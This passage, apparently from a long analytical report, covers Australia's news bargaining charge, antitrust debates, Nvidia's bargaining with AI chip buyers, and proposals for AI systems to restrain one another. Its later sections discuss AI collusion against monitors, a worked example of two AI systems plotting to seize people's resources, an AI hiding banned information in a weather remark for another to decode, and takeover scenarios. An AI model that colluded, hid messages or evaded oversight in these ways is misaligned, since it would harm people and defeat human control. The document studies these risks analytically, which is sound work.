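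The law also makes deals cheaper than the charge. According to FNSI's *Australia, arriva il News Bargaining Incentive* (2026), payments to small publishers count double. A platform with A$2 billion in advertising revenue would owe A$50 million, and a A$5 million deal with a small publisher would reduce the charge by A$10 million. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of the charge, according to Khaleej Times' *Australia to make tech companies pay more news outlets for content* (2026), so a platform cannot offset the whole charge by paying only one or two large publishers.

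The government expects fair deals to bring the media A$200 million to A$250 million a year. If the platforms pay the charge instead, it expects to collect A$350 million to A$400 million and distribute this largely according to how many editorial staff each publisher employs. Publishers as a group would receive more if every platform refused to make deals. But a publisher that receives an offer has good reason to accept it, because it would have to share the charge's proceeds with all the others. Publishers that bargain separately may settle for less than they could get together, and those without offers may get nothing if the platform's deals cancel its whole charge.

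This scheme relies mainly on the government's power to tax rather than on the publishers' ability to withhold anything. Meta calls the charge a "discriminatory tax". The charge doesn't apply to AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), although people can now get news from them too.

### The American Antitrust Institute's objection

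In her 2020 paper for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition law, Alexander opposed letting weaker firms combine against a powerful one. She argued that this creates two concentrated sides that both benefit from high final prices. A powerful buyer may earn more by sharing its suppliers' excess profits than by bargaining their prices down. The two sides do not need an illegal agreement to keep prices high, because each can see that a monopoly price gives them the most to divide.

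They may also work together against rivals. In one case Alexander cites, the retailer Toys "R" Us induced toy makers to restrict what they sold to warehouse clubs, which were undercutting it. The toy makers kept their largest customer, and shoppers lost a cheaper place to buy toys.

Alexander also expected an arms race. If hospitals merge to bargain with insurers, doctors and medical suppliers then have a reason to combine as well. Eventually there may be only a few firms at every stage of the supply chain, so the failure of one would disrupt supplies more. Courts would struggle to stop this at the right point, because almost every company deals with some buyer or supplier with market power and could use the same defence.

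Her objection fits the e-book case well. Apple and the publishers both wanted to end price competition, and readers paid higher prices as a result. But models of bargaining between two large firms support her objection only in part. In these models, a joint monopoly is worse for shoppers than competition but can be better than letting one side dictate the price. Whether the weaker side should combine therefore depends on whether competition is a realistic alternative. Alexander thought it usually was, and recommended stricter enforcement of the laws against market power and, if necessary, stronger laws. This may do little for newspapers. If Meta had more competitors, one of them might carry news to attract Meta's users, but Canadians' indifference to Meta's news block suggests that few would switch.

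Alexander accepted that legislators may have good reasons to exempt a group, such as protecting workers' living standards or family farms, but she wanted them to admit that an exemption gives up some competition for another goal. She also doubted that helping intermediaries such as news organizations would do more than enrich them. Australia's rule for distributing the charge partly addresses this concern because it rewards publishers for employing journalists, but the law cannot ensure that a publisher spends the money from a private deal on reporting.

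### Who may coordinate

The law professor Warren Grimes argued in 2001 that antitrust law should sometimes allow small firms to act together against a dominant buyer or seller. He conceded that this would probably leave market power on both sides, and that allowing it generally could set off a chain reaction of the kind Alexander feared. He thought never allowing it was worse, because small firms would be left exposed to market power that the law has failed to prevent.

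Sanjukta Paul, another law professor, offered a more fundamental reply in *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights* (2020). Antitrust law forbids independent businesses to agree on prices but lets a single company, however large, set prices for everything it sells. Paul argued that this is a choice about who may coordinate economic activity, and that it should be based on justice and social benefit. Uber, for example, sets fares for drivers it treats as independent businesses, but those drivers would risk prosecution for price-fixing if they agreed on a minimum fare.

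In 2013, while the government was suing Apple for organizing Penguin and four other publishers, it allowed Penguin to merge with Random House. The merged company could set prices for both firms' books without an agreement that a court could condemn. Merger law does set some limits, and in 2022 a court blocked the company from buying Simon & Schuster on the grounds that authors would receive lower advances. But that law applies only when companies combine, so a company that grows by itself needs no permission to coordinate more activity.

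Defenders of the current rule can answer that a company usually coordinates people to produce something, whereas the five publishers coordinated only to control prices. This is a reason to treat the two cases differently, but it does not justify every difference in treatment. Uber, for example, produces a service by matching drivers with passengers, and could do so without setting the fare.

Paul and Alexander both regard an exemption as a political choice. Alexander treats the ban on coordination among separate firms as the normal rule, to which legislators may make exceptions for good reason, while Paul thinks the ban itself also needs a good reason. Paul is right that the law already favours coordination inside large firms, but this does not mean that every weaker party should be equally free to coordinate. The five publishers were weaker than Amazon, but they sold nearly half of all e-books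 in the United States, and their readers were not organized.

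## Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers

The largest buyers of AI chips can threaten to produce their own, just as A&P used its bakeries and canneries to threaten its suppliers. Several of these buyers have produced their own chips. But Nvidia, their main supplier, still earns very high margins and has invested in many of its customers.

### Who sells to whom

Building and running a large AI model takes thousands of specialized processors. Nvidia designs most of them, pays TSMC of Taiwan to manufacture them, and buys the memory they need from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with this equipment and rent out the computing. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent it to build models, then sell the public access to them. Google is in almost every part of this chain. It buys from Nvidia and competes with it,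 and it rents computing to Anthropic while selling models of its own.

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods sold, was 74.8 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The cost of research doesn't explain so large a margin, because research and all other operating expenses came to less than 9 per cent of revenue in the accounts that Nvidia (2026) filed for the previous quarter. Operating profit in that quarter was 66 per cent of revenue. Some of that profit may be a temporary reward for having the best product during a shortage, but few firms without market power earn so much. Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s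 chip dominance* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI chips at 70 to 90 per cent, although that share has slipped in the past year or so.

Nvidia's customers are concentrated too. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre equipment in the October quarter, 56 per cent of the total. Three direct customers accounted for 14, 11 and 11 per cent of all revenue. Libnanews' *Nvidia* notes that a direct customer may be a manufacturer that builds servers for other companies, so these percentages don't show how much any one cloud company buys.

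### Chips that the buyers design

Google has used its own TPU chips since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them. Amazon designs the Trainium chips that Anthropic uses, and Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in 2023. OpenAI arranged in 2025 to develop chips with Broadcom and now has one called Jalapeno. According to NDTV's *Nvidia's AI Crown Under Threat*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, Google and OpenAI want to depend less on Nvidia in case it raises prices, runs short of chips or changes its terms.

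Bernstein analysts cited by NDTV expect custom chips to make up 10 per cent of the market in 2026 and 20 per cent in 2027. These figures are only a rough guide to how much of each company's computing runs on custom chips, since Google's share must be far above the average and OpenAI's far below it. If Bernstein is counting money spent, the figures also understate custom chips' share of computing, because a company that makes its own chips doesn't pay Nvidia's margin on them.

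Agreements for future computing have shifted further from Nvidia. Michael Cembalest of the bank JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia has 39 per cent of the leading AI developers' agreements, compared with more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. Switching has also become easier. Developers had written much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to other chips took months. One developer said that getting models running on chips from AMD, Nvidia's closest conventional rival, now took three days, down from six to twelve months a year earlier, because newer AI models did the engineering.

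ServerNews' *Без CUDA никуда?*, which retells an article from the investment site The Motley Fool, reports that Google began selling TPU systems to other companies in 2026, that Oracle's cloud will offer TPUs from 2027, and that Amazon is ready to sell Trainium to outside data centres. Galbraith treated a buyer's threat to make its own goods as restraint from the opposite side of the market. Once the buyer sells those goods to others, it competes with its supplier, so the restraint on Nvidia comes from competition. This is probably better for small AI companies, which gain nothing from a discount that Google wins from Nvidia but may be able to buy TPUs.

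### Whether Nvidia changed its terms

Nvidia's margin shows little sign that these chips have forced its prices down. It rose from 72.4 per cent in the quarter ending July 2025 to 75.0 per cent a year later. Nvidia expects it to fall to 71 or 72 per cent in the quarter ending January 2027, but Tom's Hardware attributes the fall to higher component and manufacturing costs, which Nvidia is absorbing on orders with prices already agreed.

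Nvidia plans new prices for its next financial year and expects its margin to recover only to 72 or 73 per cent. This is what one would expect if customers end up paying the entire increase in cost, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they have limited the price rise. Suppose a system sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a margin of 75 per cent. If the cost rises to $28.50 and the price stays the same, the margin falls to 71.5 per cent. If Nvidia then adds the full $3.50 to the price, it again earns $75 on each system, but the margin is only 72.5 per cent. An analyst asked on the November call whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from custom chips. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, largely avoided the question.

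Large buyers have won better terms in other ways. Nvidia normally expects payment shortly after delivery, but it gives some customers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay when they are building large data centres. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a year's delay is worth nearly 5 per cent of the price. Some of Nvidia's other concessions do not appear in its gross margin. In November 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI had saved about 30 per cent on its Nvidia computing because it could turn to Google's chips, though it had not yet used any. SemiAnalysis counted Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as the saving, treating it as a substitute for lower prices.

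That claim probably overstates the discount. If a developer buys $10 billion of equipment and the supplier buys $3 billion of the developer's shares, the supplier has given a 30 per cent discount only if the shares are worthless. If they are worth $2 billion, the discount is 10 per cent, and if they are worth the full $3 billion, there is no discount. The developer may still benefit a lot, since it gets money it might have struggled to raise elsewhere.

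AMD gave OpenAI a clearer concession in October 2025. OpenAI agreed to buy chips that would draw six gigawatts of power, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it took delivery and AMD's share price rose. This shows that a large AI developer can win large concessions from a chip maker that needs its business, but the same developer may not be able to do so with Nvidia.

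Nvidia has been building up other customers. Sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses almost tripled in the year to October 2026, while sales to the largest cloud companies rose by 71 per cent. As a result, the first group's share of data-centre sales rose from about 31 to 44 per cent. These customers give Nvidia somewhere else to sell if a large cloud company turns to its own chips. The shift is smaller than it seems, though, because the largest cloud companies also rent computing from the smaller ones.

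### Bargaining in a shortage

Galbraith expected countervailing power to fail in a shortage, and Nvidia's processors, called GPUs, have been in short supply for at least a year. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the company's November 2025 results that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). A year later, Kress said that demand still exceeded supply.

Nvidia's smaller share of future agreements may reflect the shortage rather than a loss of bargaining power. Suppose developers want chips for ten gigawatts of data centres and Nvidia can supply only four. If they buy the other six gigawatts from Google and AMD, Nvidia's share falls to 40 per cent, but it has lost no sales and has no new reason to cut its prices. Developers may have bought other chips only because they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's. Those purchases could still restrain Nvidia later, because developers will keep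 the software and staff that can handle several kinds of chip when supplies improve.

Nvidia's purchases are a second case of Galbraith's limit. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to memory. Nvidia is probably one of the largest buyers of memory ever, yet its costs are rising, and Kress indicated that it might pay suppliers in advance or help finance their new factories. Memory makers, rather than Nvidia's customers, appear to be reducing its margin.

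Custom chips such as TPUs, Trainium and Maia need the same scarce advanced memory and TSMC manufacturing capacity as Nvidia's chips. A cloud company that threatens to leave Nvidia must therefore find capacity that Nvidia has not already reserved. Nvidia's purchase commitments may make this harder, but a guaranteed buyer also encourages suppliers to build more factories, which would eventually help everyone.

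A shortage of electricity can strengthen or weaken a chip maker's bargaining position. A company with a fixed supply of power wants the chips that do the most work per watt, and it may pay a high price for them because cheaper, less efficient chips would do less computing with the same power. But a company without a powered building has no use for chips. Nvidia warned in its August filing that customers might postpone purchases if they lacked data centres, and that smaller customers struggled to secure land, power and finance. This gives Nvidia a reason to help its customers, and it has done so on a very large scale.

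### When suppliers invest in their customers

By July 2026 Nvidia held $99 billion of shares in other companies and had promised to invest another $25 billion, partly in AI developers. Cembalest calculates that Nvidia spent 58 per cent of the cash from its operations on investments and acquisitions over three quarters. To support smaller cloud companies that buy its systems, Nvidia also agrees to rent any capacity they cannot sell. These agreements were worth $36 billion in July. In return, Nvidia may receive part of what the cloud companies earn from other customers.

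Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI is the clearest example of what a supplier can get for such help. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover as much as $105 billion in lease and power payments if OpenAI defaults at a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio. The guarantees cover 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment under 20-year leases. In exchange, the site will contain only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. OpenAI gets a site that it might not have been able to finance alone, but gives up most of its freedom to use Jalapeno or any other rival chip there. This can count as successful bargaining, since Galbraith described retailers that promised to buy from one supplier in return for a lower price. But a buyer that negotiates a price for one year can threaten to switch suppliers the next, whereas OpenAI has accepted a restriction that could last two decades, though it can still buy other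 chips for other sites.

Cloud companies have made similar investments. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a reorganization in October 2025, and by the end of 2024 Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, part of it to be paid later. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, and Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic also said it would use Nvidia's systems on a large scale for the first time, starting with one gigawatt of capacity.

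Owning shares in a customer does little by itself to make a supplier charge less. If Nvidia owned 10 per cent of a developer and charged it an extra $1 billion, its stake would lose about $100 million in value, leaving it about $900 million better off. In the Texas coal study, output losses were much smaller when a mine and its customer had a common owner, but a small stake has only a little of that effect. The conditions attached to the investment matter more, especially promises to spend the money with the investor or to use its equipment exclusively.

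In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Some agreements also gave the investor rights to be consulted, a degree of control or exclusivity, and a share of revenue. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to change cloud companies, limit other firms' access to computing and skilled engineers, and give the investors sensitive information. The report made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and it came before Nvidia's largest deals.

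Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered whether it could review several partnerships as mergers. In 2024 it decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's partnership with Anthropic qualified. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The authority found that merger law did not cover these partnerships, but it did not find that they were good for competition. This leaves a gap, because a supplier can weaken a customer's ability to bargain without controlling the customer.

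### Whether users benefit

AI developers usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. These prices have fallen quickly. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens of text sent to GPT-4. In July 2024 it charged 15 cents for the same amount sent to GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that came fairly close to GPT-4 on common tests. Buyer power cannot explain much of this fall. If customers had been forcing Nvidia's prices down towards its costs, its gross margin should have fallen, but it rose from about 65 to 75 per cent over the same period.

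The cost of a token depends on the price of computing and how many tokens it produces. Suppose a developer pays $3 an hour for a chip that produces a million tokens an hour, and charges users $6 per million. If better models, software and chips raise the output to ten million tokens an hour, the cost falls to 30 cents per million, and the price falls to 60 cents if the developer keeps the same percentage markup. Rival developers might then force it to halve the markup, bringing the price to 45 cents. A developer with enough buying power to get the chip for 20 per cent less would save at most another 6 cents. The price falls by more than 90 per cent in total, and buyer power accounts for very little of that.

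Improvements of this size are plausible. Nvidia said in 2025 that its Blackwell systems produced ten times as much per megawatt as the previous generation, although a supplier's claims about its own product call for some caution. Isolating the effect of buyer power would require comparing developers that use similar models and chips but pay different prices for the chips, to see whether those that pay less also charge their users less. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the contracts are private.

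During a shortage, even a real discount may not reach users. If the number of chips is fixed, a developer that pays less for them can't serve more people, and it can keep charging what its customers will pay. The discount then moves profit from Nvidia to the developer, as Stigler would have expected. Nvidia's financial help may do more for users than a lower price would, because it can get data centres built that would not otherwise exist. Users will gain less if those data centres only take chips and electricity that somebody else would have used.

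## Proposals to have powerful AI systems restrain one another

Several writers have proposed using AI systems to stop other AI systems from deceiving their users or breaking into other computers, because people may soon be too slow to do this or unable to follow what the systems are doing. Bargaining between chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers affects what computing costs and who can get it, but does not prevent such behavior.

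### Rewards for exposing wrongdoing

The physicist and science fiction writer David Brin argued in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is to make them compete under rules that let them hold each other to account, as when opposing lawyers look for flaws in each other's cases. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. He wants AI systems to practise it on one another because he expects that only AI will be quick enough to catch other AI cheating.

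AI systems must be separate to be rivals, and Brin proposes a limited number of distinct systems of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity. He thinks people usually imagine AI instead as a set of programs controlled by a few companies and governments, as a swarm that copies itself everywhere, or as a single all-powerful machine. Because a clever system could forge an identity code, each registered system would keep a "soul kernel" in one known piece of hardware, even if most of its work happened elsewhere. Customers and other AI systems could check the kernel and refuse to deal with any system that failed the check. Less capable systems would need a registered one to vouch for them.

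The systems would then compete to expose each other's bad conduct for rewards such as extra memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Brin sees an advantage in not having to define bad conduct in advance. But somebody must decide whether an accusation is true before granting the reward, and he deliberately leaves the procedure open. In a companion blog post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin agreed with a reader that such a competition needs rules and referees, and he expected some systems to cheat anyway. He also suggested letting a system that grows large and behaves well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that the competition stays fair.

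### Getting useful work from untrusted systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, suggested in the 1980s that AI systems could control other AI systems. He set out the case in detail in 2022 and later restated it (Drexler, 2025, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*). His scheme does not require any part to be trustworthy by itself. Several AI models compete to propose and criticize plans, and people choose a plan with advice from other systems that compete to find problems in it. Specialized systems then carry out the plan in small steps, while others monitor the work and report to people.

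The usual objection is that the systems would collude, for example if the critics kept quiet about a dangerous plan. Drexler answers with a list of conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems are involved | Many systems are involved |
| The plot works even if some refuse to join | One refusal ruins the plot |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories and aims differ, or conflict |
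| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows through a few fixed channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's decisions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| All of them know these circumstances | They lack that shared knowledge |

These conditions work together. Suppose that a plot fails if any system involved exposes it, and that each system has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so. The plot survives 90 per cent of the time with two systems but only 36 per cent of the time with twenty. If the twenty are copies of one model and all decide alike, it survives 95 per cent of the time. Adding systems can even increase the risk if any two of them could carry out the plot, because twenty systems form 190 possible pairs.

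Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing an arrangement that would fail doesn't refute him. He also argues that engineers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right of the table. For instance, several independent attempts at a problem produce better answers, and an unchanging model with no memory of earlier tasks gives more stable results. This is true of systems that answer questions, but a commercial assistant is more useful if it remembers previous work and exchanges messages freely with other systems, and both features belong on the left. People may therefore buy systems that make collusion easy even if they know how to prevent it.

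### Small players, large actors and rival states

Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* starts from the idea that civilization is already a kind of superintelligence, since it combines the knowledge of many people and institutions to solve problems none could solve alone. They mostly cooperate voluntarily, and each is held in check by the rest. The institute, a non-profit that promotes advanced technology, wants to extend this framework to AI systems rather than build a single AI to run the world well. The main precedent is the United States Constitution, which divided power among institutions with conflicting aims and was designed to avoid tyranny rather than achieve an ideal result.

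The argument depends on every participant being small. A small participant needs others to cooperate with it, so it benefits from keeping the rules that make cooperation safe. Foresight Institute accepts that the argument can fail once one entity becomes so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger. Its proposal therefore resembles atomistic competition more than countervailing power, and it gives little guidance for a world in which three or four AI systems do most of the important work.

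*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems now affect society so much that policy should treat AI as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises, without assuming that it is conscious or has rights. Each actor can check the others. People can refuse to use an AI system, states can ban it or shut it down, and companies can limit its abilities or control its training data. The paper proposes institutions to strengthen these checks, including local vetoes over the use of AI, oversight bodies that can demand evidence, and publicly owned AI.

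Most of these checks restrain AI from outside, and the model doesn't rely on AI systems restraining each other. The paper's examples of AI checking the other three actors are largely harms, such as manipulating people's choices, rigging prices and spreading misinformation that weakens governments. These actions reduce an actor's power without protecting anyone from its abuse. Companies also own and train most powerful AI systems, so a company and its AI may add to each other's power. Counting them as separate actors would then make power look more balanced than it is.

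In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a related form of restraint between states in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a state which tried to gain sole control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation would deter states from trying. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and extend to strikes on data centres. Foresight Institute sees the same incentive as a danger, because a power that believes another will soon be able to take over the world has a reason to attack first, even if that belief is wrong. Whether the threat keeps the peace depends on how well each state can see what the others are building and on whether limited sabotage escalates.

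### Who takes the consumer's place

In Galbraith's retail example, the large buyer and the large seller were on opposite sides of a market, and shoppers gained only if retailers had to compete for their business.

AI systems that watch or compete with one another are usually on the same side of the market, like two manufacturers rather than a manufacturer and a supermarket. The restraint Brin describes is therefore closer to the competition that Galbraith thought had faded than to the countervailing power he thought had replaced it. The closest match to Galbraith's idea would be an AI that negotiates for buyers against one that negotiates for sellers.

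In either structure, the public corresponds to the shopper, and something must carry the benefit of the balance to them. The proposals rely on different things:

| Design | Who restrains whom | What must carry the benefit to people |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for exposure | AI systems report one another | People, or institutions loyal to them, control the rewards |
| Competing planners and critics | AI critics test AI proposals | People choose the plan and can understand the criticism |
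| A society of small players | Every participant limits the rest | People have something worth trading for |
| Four societal actors | People, states, companies and AI limit each other | People can still vote, sue and refuse to use AI |
| Deterrence between states | States threaten each other's AI projects | Governments serve their people and control their own AI |

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that many AI systems could jointly leave humans out, even if no single system took control. The European powers did something similar to Africans in the 1880s. They were wary of one another and fairly evenly matched, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part. The balance of power gave each of them some protection but did very little to protect Africans.

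The general argument that rival AI systems can protect people has four premises:

1. The systems' interests are opposed.
2. Their strength is comparable.
3. Neither gains more by joining the other than by restraining it.
4. People hold something that at least one of the systems needs.

The first three could all be true and people could still gain nothing, as in the Berlin example. If only the fourth is true, people may be valuable to a system that has no reason to treat them well. The argument therefore depends on all four, and each is uncertain.

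### Whether rivals would combine

Two systems can have different aims without having opposed interests. An interest here is only whatever the system optimizes for. Suppose that people control 60 units of computing and other resources, while systems A and B control 20 each. B proposes that they seize everything and divide it equally. If the plot succeeds, A will have 50 units, and if it fails, A will have none. If A reports the plot, it gets B's 20 units as a reward and ends up with 40. A does better on average by joining if the plot has more than an 80 per cent chance of success.

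A and B may want to use the resources for different purposes and still both prefer 50 units to 20. Similarly, a manufacturer and a supermarket chain disagree about the wholesale price but both gain from a joint monopoly. A would gain nothing from an equal split only if it cared solely about its lead over B, which is zero before and after the plot. Such fully opposed interests rule out a bargain, but they are rare.

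A developer could try to make AI systems rivals by rewarding one during training for finding faults in another's work. This may produce good critics, but a system trained this way may not care about beating its opponent, because training rewards what a system does and doesn't directly determine what it will pursue in new circumstances. Getting an AI to pursue the intended aims is the problem of alignment, which mutual restraint was supposed to make less urgent. Drexler's scheme requires less than full alignment because it can limit what the systems know, how they communicate and what they are rewarded for.

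People can also make A a better offer. In the example, they could add 10 of their own 60 units to A's reward, which would give A 50 units for reporting the plot. A would then have no reason to join even if the plot were certain to succeed. This is a fair reply to the assumption that every coalition must be AI against humanity, since people and one system can combine against another. But it works only if A expects people to keep their promise and people know enough about A to make the right offer.

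The reward also creates a problem. B has lost everything, and A now has 50 units, the same number people have left. No other system remains to report A's next plot. Handing the loser's resources to the winner destroys the balance that made the report possible, so the rules would need to give some of those resources to a new competitor or break up the winner. Brin's idea of splitting large systems would break up the winner, but the new systems would share a history and probably similar aims, and Drexler lists both as conditions that make collusion easier.

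AI systems may also be better than people at making deals. Foresight Institute describes research by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's source code. Such programs could prove how they would respond to an offer, and so cooperate where two people would be too suspicious. The institute hopes this will make new institutions possible, but warns that AI systems might "out-cooperate" humans through stronger commitments. Limits on communication may be hard to enforce. The institute cites a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI that was forbidden to disclose bad news about a company hid it in a remark about the weather, which another AI decoded.

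Some critics of Drexler's approach go further and argue that very capable systems could cooperate without communicating. Each could work out that the others would reason as it did, and act on the expectation that they would cooperate. The reply is that such a system could also infer that some of the others had different aims and were looking for plots to expose. The critics' argument is much stronger for copies of one system than for systems that differ and know little about each other. Today's leading models are similar, and companies train them by broadly similar methods, but neither side has shown how far this similarity would carry over to more capable models.

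Hendrycks considered a standing coalition of AI systems that would use its combined strength against any AI that harmed people. He called it an "AI Leviathan", after the sovereign that keeps the peace in Thomas Hobbes's political theory. He recognized that its members might collude. A coalition strong enough to defeat any single AI could also be strong enough to defeat its makers. The usual remedies are to keep the members diverse and essential resources under human control, but both weaken the coalition against the outside AIs it is meant to stop.

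The danger is similar when governments rely on AI for defence. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that armed forces will eventually depend on AI to protect them from other countries' AI. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to overthrow both governments, even if they had different goals. Deterrence would then fail in a way that it did not during the Cold War, because the two sides' nuclear weapons could not make an agreement with each other.

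### How equal the systems would be

The leading AI systems are now close in ability. According to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another on the relevant measures for the last couple of years, and users can replace one company's assistant with another's fairly easily. This is good evidence that no company has yet been able to keep a long lead. Similar ability doesn't mean equal power, though, because a company with ten times the computing capacity can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model.

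The gap could also grow quickly once AI does most of the research that improves AI. Suppose one company reaches this point three months before its nearest rival, and its research then goes ten times as fast. By the time the rival gets there, the leader has made another 30 months of progress at the old rate, and its system may be far too advanced for the rival's system to check. Planned Obsolescence concludes that people might have to rely on Claude, Anthropic's AI, to protect them from Claude itself.

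The chance that one AI developer pulls too far ahead for its rivals to restrain it depends mostly on how much AI speeds up research. If scarce chips or slow experiments limited the speedup to a factor of two, the leader would make only six months' worth of progress in three months, and a rival might catch up by copying published methods or hiring the leader's staff. At a factor of fifty, the leader would make more than twelve years' worth of progress in the same three months. A balance that looks stable today could therefore disappear in a few months, and no law of economics guarantees that it would return. Even if power gives others a reason to organize against it, as Galbraith thought, rivals that had fallen too far behind could do little to restrain the leader.

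Governments could try to keep several companies equally advanced in AI. Planned Obsolescence argues that this is hard to arrange precisely, and that a closer race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe. The blog prefers to require companies to sell any model they use internally. A rival could then use the leader's best AI in its own research, and the public could use it for defence. The blog would also require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company's orders, with outside inspectors to confirm that nobody had secretly trained them otherwise. These rules may well narrow the gap between companies, but selling all models also makes them available to people who want to misuse them.

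### What people have to offer

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and his co-authors have argued that negotiation requires a balance of power. A system that could take what it wanted would not need to bargain for it. This objection can be overcome even if people are weaker than the AI systems, but only if people can withhold something that at least one system wants.

People can clearly restrain AI systems at present, because they own the data centres, run the power stations and chip factories, and decide which systems to buy or switch off. This power is less secure than it looks, because companies are working to automate much of the labour behind it, and a service that hospitals and banks depend on is disruptive to turn off. Canadian news publishers show how such power can fail, since even a law could not help them against Meta once it chose to do without their news.

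Foresight Institute hopes that people will still have a comparative advantage, in which case trade can benefit both parties even if one is better at everything. For example, suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one design or make one repair. The AI gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, but the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person five designs for each repair, both gain.

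This reasoning is correct but assumes that the AI can't take the person's resources. If the land and energy that support one person could run another machine, that machine would make 10 repairs an hour instead of one. An AI that did not respect property would therefore gain more by taking the land than by trading. Comparative advantage gives AI systems a reason to trade with people within a framework of rights, but not enough reason to keep the framework. Foresight Institute recognizes that its argument fails if involuntary dealings become possible, so it emphasizes computer security and keeping every participant small.

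Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic. His model implies that, under "surprisingly weak conditions", an acquisitive, misaligned system would refrain from taking everything. He applies three ideas economists have long used to explain why powerful rulers sometimes restrain themselves. A ruler whose subjects can leave has to treat them well enough to keep them. One who takes a share of everything they produce loses income if they become poor, and one who wants to borrow again has to repay his debts.

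Suppose, to illustrate the idea about shares of output, that people have 100 units of wealth and produce 40 more each year as long as they can keep half of what they produce. A ruler can seize the 100 once or collect 20 a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, 20 a year for ever is worth 400 today, so a patient ruler leaves people their wealth. But if machines could produce the same 40 units without people, the ruler could keep all of it, which would be worth 800, and would no longer have a financial reason to leave people anything. Even when this kind of restraint holds, it falls well short of good treatment, because the ruler still takes half of what people produce.

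Competition for subjects is the closest of Thompson's three ideas to the mechanism Galbraith eventually relied on. If several AI systems each gained from people working with them or buying from them, people could leave a system that treated them badly, just as shoppers can leave an expensive supermarket. This could work even if the systems weren't enemies and didn't report one another's crimes, but only if they didn't agree to divide people among themselves and people remained worth competing for.

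### Judging between AI systems

Even if the systems have good reasons to expose one another, people must still decide which of them to believe. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government rely on an unstated assumption that the people who oversee an authority can roughly match its understanding. When this assumption holds, different checks are independent, so if one is weak, the others still work. For example, if a central bank explains its reasoning poorly, legislators can still question its officials, judge its record on inflation and replace its leaders.

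Rost argues that the checks would fail together if the authority were a superintelligence. People could not follow its explanations, assess its answers to their questions or tell when it deserved a penalty, because all three require the ability to evaluate what it does. If three checks each miss a fifth of serious abuses, together they miss fewer than one in a hundred when their failures are independent, but one in five when they all fail in the same cases.

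This argument concerns a single AI with legal authority, and Rost suggests that several systems that check one another might ease some of the problems, especially the danger of relying on one system that could fail. A second AI can do some of the evaluation that people can't. But if it accuses the first of hiding a flaw in a plan and the first denies it, people have to settle the dispute. A third AI can give an opinion, but people then have to decide whether to trust it. Adding AI reviewers therefore helps only if people can judge the dispute more easily than the original plan.

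People can sometimes check an AI's answer even if they could not have found it themselves. An AI that claims to have found a security flaw in a program can demonstrate it by breaking in, and a computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues built on this difference in 2018 when they proposed "debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge and each points out the weakest step in the other's case. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

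Other disputes have no such test. One system might recommend a thirty-year plan for the economy, and another might call it a disguised attempt to make people dependent on AI. Both can argue at length, and the plan's results will arrive too late to settle the dispute. Rost suggests limiting a superintelligent authority to areas where people can judge it by its results. The same limit would suit AI systems that check each other, but it would exclude many of the decisions on which people would most want a second opinion.

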